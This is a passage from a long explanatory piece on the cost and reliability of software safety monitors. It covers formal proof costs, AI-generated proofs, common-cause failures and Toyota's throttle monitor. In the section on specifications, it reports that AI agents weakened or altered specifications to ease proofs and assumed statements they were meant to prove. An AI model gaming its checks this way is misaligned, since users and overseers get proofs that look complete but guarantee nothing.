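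Strict certification without a full proof can cost more than seL4's proof did. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, have seven levels. The usual rule of thumb for level 6 is $1,000 a line, from design through certification. (Ganssle quotes the seL4 team as saying $10,000, but their page now gives $1,000, which also matches what one maker of certified kernels reported spending.) Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security. The people who make this comparison also tend to be in the business of proving software. Still, level 6 requires no proof about the code itself, so the seL4 team seems to have got more assurance for less money.

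### Small programs are disproportionately cheap to prove

Proof effort grows roughly with the square of the program's size, according to the 2016 blog post. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs that found a similar pattern.

The kernel's proof took about 12 person-years for 8,700 lines. If effort were proportional to length, an 870-line monitor would take 1.2 person-years and a million-line program about 1,400. If effort grows with the square of length, the monitor takes about six weeks and the large program about 160,000 person-years. Neither calculation is a forecast, since a program made of well-separated modules should be easier to prove than a tightly interwoven kernel. But Klein also judged that proving a system of millions of lines fully correct was infeasible with the methods of the time.

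Klein's alternative was to confine the proof to a small part of the system. The example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. Linux, about a million lines of unverified code, handles the network traffic. A manager program of about 2,000 lines controls which network Linux can reach. When the user switches networks, the manager shuts down that copy of Linux, clears the network cards and starts a fresh copy. The kernel underneath already has a proof. At $350 a line, proving the manager would cost $700,000, compared with $350 million for Linux.

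Developers also have to update a proof when they change the program. Donaldson reports that when the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, redoing the proof took about a person-year. A monitor's proof stays valid when developers change the primary controller, as long as the proof assumed nothing about that controller.

### How safety standards reward a monitor

Safety standards require more work on software whose failure would do more harm. The aviation standard DO-178C has five levels. Developers must meet 71 objectives for Level A, which covers software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, and 26 for Level D.

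A monitor can lower the assurance level required of the program it watches. Suppose a faulty autopilot could push the aircraft's nose down near the ground, whereas losing the autopilot only means the pilot has to fly by hand. If a monitor reliably disconnects the autopilot when it malfunctions, the monitor needs level A, but the autopilot needs only the level appropriate to its loss. The developers must show that the monitor detects the dangerous faults and is independent of the autopilot.

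The car standard ISO 26262 has a similar rule. Developers can assign a requirement of the strictest level to the monitor and apply only their normal quality management to the monitored program, again only if they show the two are sufficiently independent.

This rough calculation assumes a program of 100,000 lines and a monitor of 2,000. It uses costs of $30 a line for ordinary development and, for the strict process, the $1,000 a line from security certification.

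| | Strict process for the whole program | Strict process for the monitor only |
|---|---|---|
| Program | $100 million | $3 million |
| Monitor | none | $2 million |
| Total | $100 million | $5 million |

With proof instead of certification, at $350 a line on top of the $30, the total is $38 million for the long program and $3.8 million for the short one. This probably understates the saving, because the calculation uses the same price per line for both.

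These savings assume that the system has a safe state. If losing the function is catastrophic, as with an aircraft's flight controls, a monitor that only switches things off does not lower the required level. The developers also need a backup controller built to the strict level. A 5,000-line backup adds another $5 million, which doubles the cost of the cheaper design.

### Sha's model of where to spend the effort

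A team with a fixed budget could put all its effort into one good program or divide it between several. Sha proposed a simple model of this choice, which the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* sets out. It starts from three observations: complex programs have more bugs, the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits the first two is

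R = exp(−kCt/E)

Here R is the probability that the program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort put into it, and k is a constant. If kCt is 1 and E is 10, R is 0.905. Doubling the effort raises R to 0.951, and doubling it again raises R only to 0.975.

Suppose the team has 10 units of effort in total. It could write three versions of the program and let them vote, so that the system works if at least two versions do. If each version has reliability r, the system's reliability is r³ + 3r²(1 − r). The team could instead divide the effort evenly between the full program and a backup a tenth as complex, so that the system works if either does. If their reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, the system's reliability is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

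| Design | Reliability of each version | Reliability of the system | Failures in 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.905 | 0.905 | 95 |
| Three versions that vote | 0.741 | 0.833 | 167 |
| Full program and simple backup | 0.819 and 0.980 | 0.996 | 4 |

Voting lowers reliability here because each version gets only a third of the effort. The backup does well partly because it is simple. If it were as complex as the main program, the system's reliability would be 0.967, or 33 failures in 1,000 missions.

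The figure of 0.996 is a best case, however, because it assumes that the two programs fail independently and that the switch is perfect and costs nothing to build. In practice, one cause may disable both programs. If the monitor detects only 90 percent of the main program's failures, reliability drops to 0.979, which means 21 failures per thousand instead of 4. If it detects fewer than about 48 percent, the team would have done better to spend everything on a single version.

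The model also counts a system running on its backup as working, although the backup may do much less than the full program. The full program now gets only half the effort, so it fails in 181 missions out of 1,000 instead of 95. Users are much safer, but they lose the full service about twice as often.

Sha's formula is based on general observations rather than measured failure rates, so its exact numbers matter less than the comparison between designs. It still gives a reason to prefer one simple backup to several complex versions, and it shows how much the system's reliability depends on the switch.

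### What the price of a monitor leaves out

The team pays for software once but for hardware in every unit. Ganssle's separate watchdog processor costs about fifty cents, which is negligible on a satellite. Over a million washing machines, it comes to $500,000, enough to prove about 1,400 lines of code at $350 a line.

The machine may also perform worse, because simple monitors use wide safety margins. A warehouse robot with such margins will move fewer boxes each day, which costs the operator money.

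False alarms cost money too. Suppose a company has 1,000 delivery robots, each working 3,000 hours a year, and the monitor needlessly stops each robot once every 500 hours. That makes 6,000 stops a year. If each restart takes a staff member ten minutes, the restarts take 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. People may also switch off a monitor that raises false alarms too often.

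Finally, engineers have to show that the monitor is independent and that its intervention works. They must look for anything it shares with the monitored program, such as a power supply, a clock, a sensor or a mistaken requirement, and look again when the design changes. They also have to work out the recovery region and test the switch. The amount of work depends little on the monitor's length, so a price per line can be misleading for a very small monitor. At $350 a line, a 200-line monitor comes to $70,000, but the analysis it needs could easily cost more than that.

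### AI-written proofs

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI was about to make proof much cheaper and bring it into mainstream software engineering. On this account, the expected cost of bugs in most programs has been lower than the cost of proving them absent, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Language models can write proofs, and their invalid attempts do little harm because a small, trustworthy checker rejects them and the model can try again.

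The results of 2026 mostly support this. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reports that earlier AI systems for the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) had proved between 12 and 48 percent of the theorems in their tests. Its system gives a general coding agent a whole theorem and up to thirty attempts to prove it. The system checks each proof and also rejects attempts that leave out a step or drop the theorem. The agent proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. It also proved all 217 theorems in a safety proof for parts of the Rust programming language's standard library.

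People had already stated those theorems, so the agent only had to find the proofs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested a task closer to ordinary programming, in which the model receives a specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95 percent of 423 specifications, with up to 50 model calls for each.

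On seL4, an earlier system had proved fewer than 10 percent of a set of test theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.6 percent, using small models trained on existing proofs. Experts who worked with the system had to write about 80 percent less of the proofs themselves.

There are fewer figures for cost. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent turned a human-written proof into 1,938 lines that a computer could check, for $139 in model use, or about 7 cents a line. Ganssle's figure of $5 million for seL4 works out to $25 a line for 200,000 lines of proof. The $139 leaves out the time of the people who guided the agent, and the two proofs are about different things, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 350.

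Some teams now use AI to verify existing programs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a program, write specifications for it and prove theorems in the proof assistant Lean, with almost no human labour. On three real programs, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. Lean's developers report that one researcher using AI verified part of the smart-contract language Move in 27 working days, instead of an estimated five to six months. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several companies hope to verify large applications in hours or days.

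### A whole operating system in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching, and several of the programs that run on it. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including the development of a new proof framework. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines, six times the length of the original seL4 proof, but a computer checked the proofs, so the researchers did not have to read them.

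In some ways this proof goes further than the original seL4 proof. It covers several processors running at once, power failures, and the start-up code, which the 2009 proof left out. It also applies to the finished binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, some of which could crash it, and one in the official model of the processor.

The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of kernel, plus the rent for some large computers. The researchers' time cost more, because they wrote 6,058 prompts, typically 13 words long, and designed much of the overall structure. Even if both had worked on nothing else for 102 days, their time would come to a little over half a person-year, or about $110,000 at Ganssle's rate. The total would be about $17 per line of kernel before the computer rental, compared with $350 or more for seL4 and $20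 to $40 for writing ordinary firmware.

Few teams could match this yet, because the two researchers are experts in both operating systems and proof. But a proof now takes so much less work that avoiding that work is no longer a sufficient reason to use a monitor for a program of this size.

Keeping the proof up to date also takes less work than it used to. The researchers updated it 26 times, each time for a new version of xv6. Among the 25 updates they could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. Many of the changes to xv6 were small, so it would be unfair to compare these times with the person-year for a new seL4 feature. But every change to the source code altered the binary file and so broke parts of the proof.

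A watchdog is still useful alongside the theorem, which limits what xv6 may print on the screen but does not guarantee that it will print anything. A kernel that hung forever would not violate the theorem, but it would stop kicking its watchdog.

### The specification still costs money

A proof checker can't detect a mistake in the specification, so the work of writing it carefully adds to the cost of a proof. The main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the official model of the processor. Anyone who wants to know exactly what the proof guarantees has to understand these definitions, which are more than two-thirds as long as the kernel.

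AI agents can make this harder. Early in the xv6 project, they sometimes changed a specification to make the proof easier, or weakened it until it guaranteed nothing useful. The researchers then put specifications and proofs in separate files to make clear which files the agents should leave alone. Even then, one theorem about power failures assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it showed nothing about whether files survive. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

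*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes a similar experience with a much smaller program, a solver for logic puzzles. Spiwack tried to write only the specifications and leave the program and proofs to an agent. The most important condition was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack at first left parts of it out, so the agent spent a long time on something it could not prove. The agent also altered specifications and assumed statements it was supposed to prove. Generating the proofs took roughly 100 times as much AI usage as generating the program. The whole project went considerably faster than programming and proving by hand, but Spiwack thinks writing the program by hand without a proof would have been faster still.

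Missing specifications are a problem too. Ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that another AI agent attacked it with 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. But a 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes could crash the part that reads archives, which nobody had specified or proved anything about. The tests also found a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs, which the proof had assumed to be correct.

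A supervisor that restarted the program without the bad file would have contained the crash, and nobody would have had to specify the archive reader. Needing less specification is probably the monitor's most durable cost advantage. Monitors used to save money mainly because engineers had less to prove, but as proofs get cheaper, the savings come increasingly from having less to specify. The rule that a microwave must not heat with its door open takes one line, whereas a full specification of the oven's program has to cover every button, timer and display.

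### Cheap proofs also improve monitors

Engineers have kept monitors simple largely because they had to verify them. If an AI agent can prove a 5,000-line monitor correct for a few dollars a line, designers can afford one that calculates its safe region more precisely and so restricts the primary controller less. They can also verify the backup controller and the switch, and redo the proofs whenever the machine changes.

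A verified kernel can also save hardware by isolating the monitor from the primary controller's software faults well enough for the two to share a chip, although both will still stop if that chip fails.

Making proofs easier to write helps less where a monitor relies on measurements of the outside world. An agent could prove that the code implements the braking car's 6-metre rule correctly, but not that the sensors will always tell a parked lorry from a moving car.

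## How much safety can be claimed for a monitored system?

Sha's model multiplied the failure probabilities of a program and its backup, which is right only if the two fail independently. The same condition applies to any system with a second line of defence. Suppose a nuclear reactor has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down. Each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs shutting down. Because channels tend to fail on the same demands, the pair may fail far more often than the one demand in a million that multiplication gives.

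### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which checks radar reflections against 15 conditions and decides whether to launch. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that no common test would filter out shared mistakes. The researchers ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

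The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two inputs. Similar teaching does not explain this, because all the shared faults the researchers analysed involved programs from both universities.

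Some of the mistakes were easy to make. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times. The first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

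The experiment covered one problem, and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing the critics of inaccurate statements. Knight and Leveson had concluded that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but had not called it useless.

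Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and got the same kind of result. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different agents and programming languages did not prevent these shared failures. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

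Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of the failures. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173.

### Why hard cases defeat both channels

Some demands are harder than others for both channels. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. If neither channel's failure influences the other's, both fail on one hard demand in 100, which is one in 10,000 of all demands. This is a hundred times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying the two channels' overall failure rates.

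Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the probabilities that each channel fails on a particular demand. Their covariance measures how much they rise and fall together across demands. In the example it is 0.000099, so it accounts for nearly all the joint failures. It would be zero if all demands were equally hard. It could be negative if each channel were more reliable on the demands that the other was more likely to fail, but Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no way to show this with high confidence for a particular system.

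### Why testing does not settle the matter

Engineers could in principle ignore the covariance and test the whole system, which works for modest targets. About 4,600 randomly chosen demands without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, if the demands are typical of real use and the testers notice every failure.

The targets for aircraft are much stricter. Littlewood and Rushby explain the usual figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. Each may occur at most once in a billion hours if none is to be expected in the life of the fleet.

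Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.1 million years was the expected wait for one failure of a system that fails once in ten billion hours. One failure is also poor evidence of a system's failure rate. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), they calculate that testers would need to see three failures to distinguish such a system reliably from one ten times worse, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

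Developers sometimes estimate a program's failure rate by extrapolating from how quickly it has improved as they removed bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate was known after each repair. The program would have reached the target failure rate after about 17 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal use.

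Testers also cannot confirm that two or more versions of a very reliable system fail independently, although they can sometimes show that they do not. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Anyone who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a system of three voting versions, which is more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson could observe joint failures only because their programs were unreliable enough to produce them.

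### Asking whether the second channel is perfect

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it tests itself and manages its own spare hardware. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail at most once per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software.

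Littlewood and Rushby wrote about this pair of systems after one of the two researchers had helped assess it in the early 1990s. The secondary system was so simple that it might have had no design faults. Their paper calls such a channel perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously, however long it is in use. The paper leaves out hardware breakdowns, which are better understood. A correct channel may still not be perfect, because its specification may be mistaken.

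Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has five steps:

1. If A works, the reactor shuts down.
2. If A fails and B is perfect, B shuts the reactor down.
3. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives, and no demand changes that. For someone who already knows pA and pB, a failure of A on this demand is no evidence about whether B is perfect. The probability of both is therefore pA × pB.
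5. An imperfect B might still work on this demand, but the worst case is that it fails whenever A does. The system therefore fails with probability at most pA × pB.

Step 4 would not work with "B fails" in place of "B is imperfect". A demand on which A fails is probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail on it too. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on the demand. Hard demands cannot invalidate the result later either, because step 5 already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

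*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) uses two urns to explain how a finished program, which either is or isn't imperfect, can have a probability of being imperfect. The first urn holds a ball for every demand that could occur, coloured black if A fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for every program that similar teams could have written for B by the same methods, coloured black if the program is imperfect. Building B means drawing one ball from the second urn, and a demand means drawing one from the first. The system can fail only if both balls are black, and neither draw affects the other.

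If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is one in 100,000 demands. This bound is usually pessimistic, since most imperfect programs work most of the time.

### The common-cause term

In practice, an assessor has to estimate pA and pB, and the evidence for one may affect the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor will also have less confidence in B. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links arise only from something the two channels have in common, such as a sensor or a mistaken idea of what is dangerous. They cover all of these with one number, C, the assessor's probability that a common cause exists, and assume that both channels then fail for certain. The bound becomes

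P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

With C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², this gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of that comes from C. The value of C follows British practice. Assessors there commonly accept no claimed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and the recommended limit for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems is 10⁻⁵.

| C | A fails | B is imperfect | Bound for the system |
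|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The second row is the example in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter that restates the result for safety assessors. Reducing the doubt about B tenfold nearly halves the bound, but further work on either channel barely lowers it unless C also falls.

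Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be a plausible estimate for genuine common causes when the channels share very little. They still recommend 10⁻⁵, because C also has to cover any other link between the assessor's two estimates. They leave open whether this limit means that very strong claims deserve suspicion or that their own method is too crude for such claims. The first explanation seems hard to dismiss, since the A340's fuel emergency was, in their view, essentially a common-cause failure. Zhao and colleagues cite one such claim, of 10⁻⁹ failures per demand for the combined safety systems of a British reactor design, which is 10,000 times smaller than the limit Littlewood and Rushby recommend for common causes alone.

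### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo consider C very hard to estimate, because people are bad at judging how strongly two uncertain quantities depend on each other. Their alternative needs only a claim and a level of doubt for each channel. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². Multiplying the claims (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷) and adding the doubts (5% + 5% = 10%) shows that the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in ten million.

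If both channel claims are true, the system's failure probability is below the product of the two claimed bounds. The system claim can therefore be false only if at least one channel claim is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the two doubts, whether or not they are independent.

The remaining 10 percent doubt matters because the claim doesn't limit how often the system could fail if the assessor is wrong. A single average figure has to include that possibility. In this example, Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound on the average is about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands, because the assessor might be wrong about both channels at once, and neither might work.

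That is far too pessimistic for a channel that has passed any serious testing. Zhao and colleagues take a nearly identical example and also assume the assessor is certain that pA is no worse than 10⁻³ and pB no worse than 10⁻¹. The average then falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Ruling out very bad values can therefore matter more than making the main claims more ambitious.

### What a second channel costs in false alarms

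If either channel can shut down the reactor, either can also do so needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the two risks differently, because a missed detection can occur only on a demand, whereas a false alarm can occur at any time in normal running. If there are d demands a year, then

missed detections per year ≤ d × (C + pA × pB)

false alarms from B per year ≤ f × q

Here q is the probability that B has a fault that can cause false alarms, and f is how often B would raise them if it had such a fault.

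Suppose the reactor faces two demands a year. A alone would miss an average of 0.002 demands a year. With the values from the main example, adding B reduces this to 0.00004. If q is 0.01 and a faulty B would cause one needless shutdown every ten years, B also adds an average of 0.001 needless shutdowns a year. Over 1,000 years of operation, B would therefore prevent about two missed demands and cause about one needless shutdown.

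Littlewood and Rushby compare the rates by multiplying each one by the harm the event causes. The second channel is clearly worth having for a reactor, but it would not be for a machine where an unnecessary stop did more than about twice as much harm as a missed detection.

### When an alarm only stops the output

Many monitors can't bring the whole machine to a safe state. They can only mark the primary controller's output as wrong, so that other systems ignore it. Littlewood and Rushby call this a monitored architecture. The primary controller works continuously, so the calculation uses failures per hour instead of failures per demand:

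undetected failures per hour ≤ M + F × pB

F is the primary controller's failure rate, pB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting those failures, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor.

Suppose the primary controller fails once in 100,000 hours, pB is 10⁻³ and M is 10⁻⁸. Undetected failures then occur at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, 500 times less often than controller failures. The controller still fails as often as before, but in nearly all these cases the aircraft gets no output instead of a wrong one, so the design is only as safe as whatever takes over. This suits aircraft, which have spare engines, sensors and computers in case of physical breakdowns. Aviation guidelines allow developers to meet assurance level A with a level C controller and a level A monitor.

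Littlewood and Rushby expect M to be less of an obstacle than C, because engineers can reduce M by giving the monitor its own sensors and taking its rules directly from the safety case. That may be too hopeful, since separate sensors will not help if the people who wrote the safety case misunderstood the machine.

False alarms come entirely from the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a false alarm would be dangerous, the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes them should be as low as 10⁻⁶. Testing can ease this requirement by showing that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise a false alarm. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design for the A300 whose displays went blank during a stall.

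### Estimating the chance of imperfection

All these bounds depend on pB, which Littlewood and Rushby admit no one has experience assessing. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, formally verified channel, and use 10⁻² in their example to be cautious.

An assessor who puts pB at 10⁻² is claiming that 99 out of 100 programs built in the same way would be perfect. Ordinary methods fell far short of that in the two programming experiments. Among the programs that had passed 200 tests, 21 of the 27 written by students and 21 of the 48 written by AI agents failed at least once in a million inputs. However, these programs were more complicated than a good monitor should be, and nobody had proved them correct.

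A computer-checked proof is the best evidence for the claim that channel B is perfect, but the specification may still be wrong, or the proof may omit something, such as a sensor. Testing helps mainly by exposing imperfection. If B fails even once in its final assessment, the claim is false, and Littlewood and Rushby say the developers must replace the whole channel.

A long series of successful tests adds surprisingly little confidence that a program is perfect, because a program that fails once in a billion demands would pass them too. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, calling a channel quasi-perfect if its probability of failing on a demand is below some very small number ε. For a reactor with two demands a year over a 50-year lifetime, an ε of 10⁻⁴ would give a 99 percent chance of no failure.

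In one of their examples, ε is 10⁻⁶ and the assessor is 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of programs built like B are perfect. The table shows upper bounds on the remaining doubt after B has run a number of tests without failing.

| Successful tests | Doubt that B is perfect | Doubt that B is quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 0.00013% |

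A quasi-perfect B can still fail, and its rare failures might coincide exactly with those of A, so the bound becomes ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB, where pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. This bound can't fall below ε if pA is greater than ε. With the reactor's ε of 10⁻⁴, it would be worse than the 2 × 10⁻⁵ in Littlewood and Rushby's example, so a stronger claim needs a smaller ε and many more tests. The advantage of claiming quasi-perfection rather than perfection is also much smaller for the whole system than the table suggests. If pA is 10⁻⁴, the bound after ten million successful tests is 10⁻⁶ when the assessor claims quasi-perfection and 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ for perfection.

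A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper doubted that assessors would find any of this easier in practice. An assessor unwilling to describe their full uncertainty may be just as unwilling to commit to two or three points on it, since the legal consequences of a mistake are the same. Zhao and colleagues reply that with their method assessors at least no longer have to judge how the channels depend on each other, and that an assessor who cannot justify these few numbers should refuse to make a claim.

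## When does a monitor share the failure it is meant to catch?

Littlewood and Rushby's common-cause term is the probability that a single cause disables both a system and its backup. To look for such causes in a real design, engineers divide it into fault containment regions, which are parts whose internal faults cannot spread to the other parts. Two chips with separate clocks, power supplies and inputs can form two regions, but two programs on one chip usually can't, because a stray write to memory may damage both.

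### Why a region cannot police itself

Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told a jury that the boundary of a region is like a moat that good data can cross but faults cannot (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Inside the region, a fault can do anything, including damage the code that is supposed to detect it. If a processor starts to add incorrectly, a self-test on that processor may also add incorrectly and report no fault. Koopman compared this to proofreading your own paper, where you always miss a typo somewhere.

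Self-tests still catch most faults, perhaps 19 out of 20 according to a 2001 paper that Koopman cited. Whether that is enough depends on how many machines are in use. Koopman's *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) assumes that a chip has one hardware fault every 100,000 hours and that 2 percent of these faults are dangerous. One year's production of the Toyota Camry, about 430,000 cars, is driven for about 157 million hours a year. That gives about 31 dangerous faults a year for each chip in the design. These figures are rough, but if self-tests caught 19 out of 20 dangerous faults, one or two a year would still get through.

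The remedy is two regions that check each other, each with its own inputs. Suppose two chips each read their own sensor on the accelerator pedal and exchange results. If one measures 15 degrees and the other 16, they keep running. If one measures 16 and the other 30, both shut down, because neither can determine which is wrong. Koopman said that railway systems can shut down like this because a second pair of computers takes over. An aircraft engine has to try to restart after a shutdown.

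### What a monitor can share with its subject

| Shared | How one cause can defeat both | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A crash stops the program and the check together, as on Clementine | A second chip |
| Clock | The clock stops, and so does the countdown | A separate oscillator |
| Power | One voltage disturbance upsets both | Separate supplies |
| Memory | A stray write corrupts the data and the copy used to check them | Separate memory, or hardware that blocks such writes |
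| Sensors | Both act on the same wrong reading | A second sensor with its own wiring and input circuit |
| Specification | Both follow the same mistaken requirement | Rules for the monitor taken from the safety case |
| Designers | Both teams overlook the same awkward case | Different people and methods, which help only partly |

An engineer can find a shared power supply by reading a circuit diagram, but no diagram shows a misunderstanding shared by the people who wrote the monitor and the software it checks. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes without talking to each other.

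### Toyota's electronic throttle

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine and so how much power it produces. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the cable with sensors, a computer and a motor. The computer had a main processor and a second chip that monitored it.

Some Toyota drivers reported that their cars accelerated on their own. In August 2009, a Toyota-made Lexus reached more than 100 miles per hour near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people inside. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States because of floor mats and sticking pedals, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Congress asked whether the electronics might also be to blame, and NASA engineers helped investigate.

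The question came before a jury in October 2013. A 2005 Camry had crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Koopman and the software consultant Michael Barr testified as experts for the plaintiffs. Koopman had not seen Toyota's source code, but Barr's team had studied it over about 18 months in a secure room.

Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describes a main processor running 24 tasks. One of them, known publicly as Task X, calculated the throttle angle from the position of the pedal, and a separate task drove the motor to that angle. Barr argued that the driver could lose control of the throttle like this:

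1. A software bug or a stray particle flips one bit in the operating system's list of running tasks, and Task X stops.
2. The motor task keeps the throttle at the last angle in memory, whatever the driver does with the accelerator.
3. The five fail-safe modes, which should limit the engine's power or switch it off, do nothing, because the code for all five is in Task X.
4. The watchdog does nothing either, because a timer interrupt keeps kicking it.

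According to Barr, the watchdog could detect the death of only one task, which ran every millisecond. It could also detect an overloaded processor to some extent, but a dead task reduces the load. Requiring every task to check in before each kick would have revealed that Task X was missing. Barr notes that Toyota put a better watchdog in the Prius of the same year.

Barr lists what happened when each of the 24 tasks died, based on car tests or analysis of the code. The watchdog reset the computer in one case. In eight others, something else cut the power or stalled the engine, sometimes only after the driver had moved a pedal. The remaining 15 deaths went undetected in at least one test.

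The monitor chip was supposed to be the final safeguard. It could detect that Task X had died through a "brake echo check", in which the main processor had to report the brake pedal's state back to the chip. But the check worked only when the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking when the task died had to lift their foot off the pedal completely, which few people would do in a car that was speeding up. In one test, with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the car passed 90 miles per hour, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

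Barr proposed that the monitor chip reset the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already had the inputs and memory it needed, so the rule would have added nothing to the cost of each car. Toyota had not reviewed the chip's software because the supplier did not give Toyota the source code.

Koopman objected mainly to the hardware. The pedal had two sensors, but a single input block on the monitor chip converted both signals from voltages to numbers. If that block failed, it could send both processors the same false pedal position, and neither would have another reading to check it against. Koopman concluded that the two chips formed a single fault containment region.

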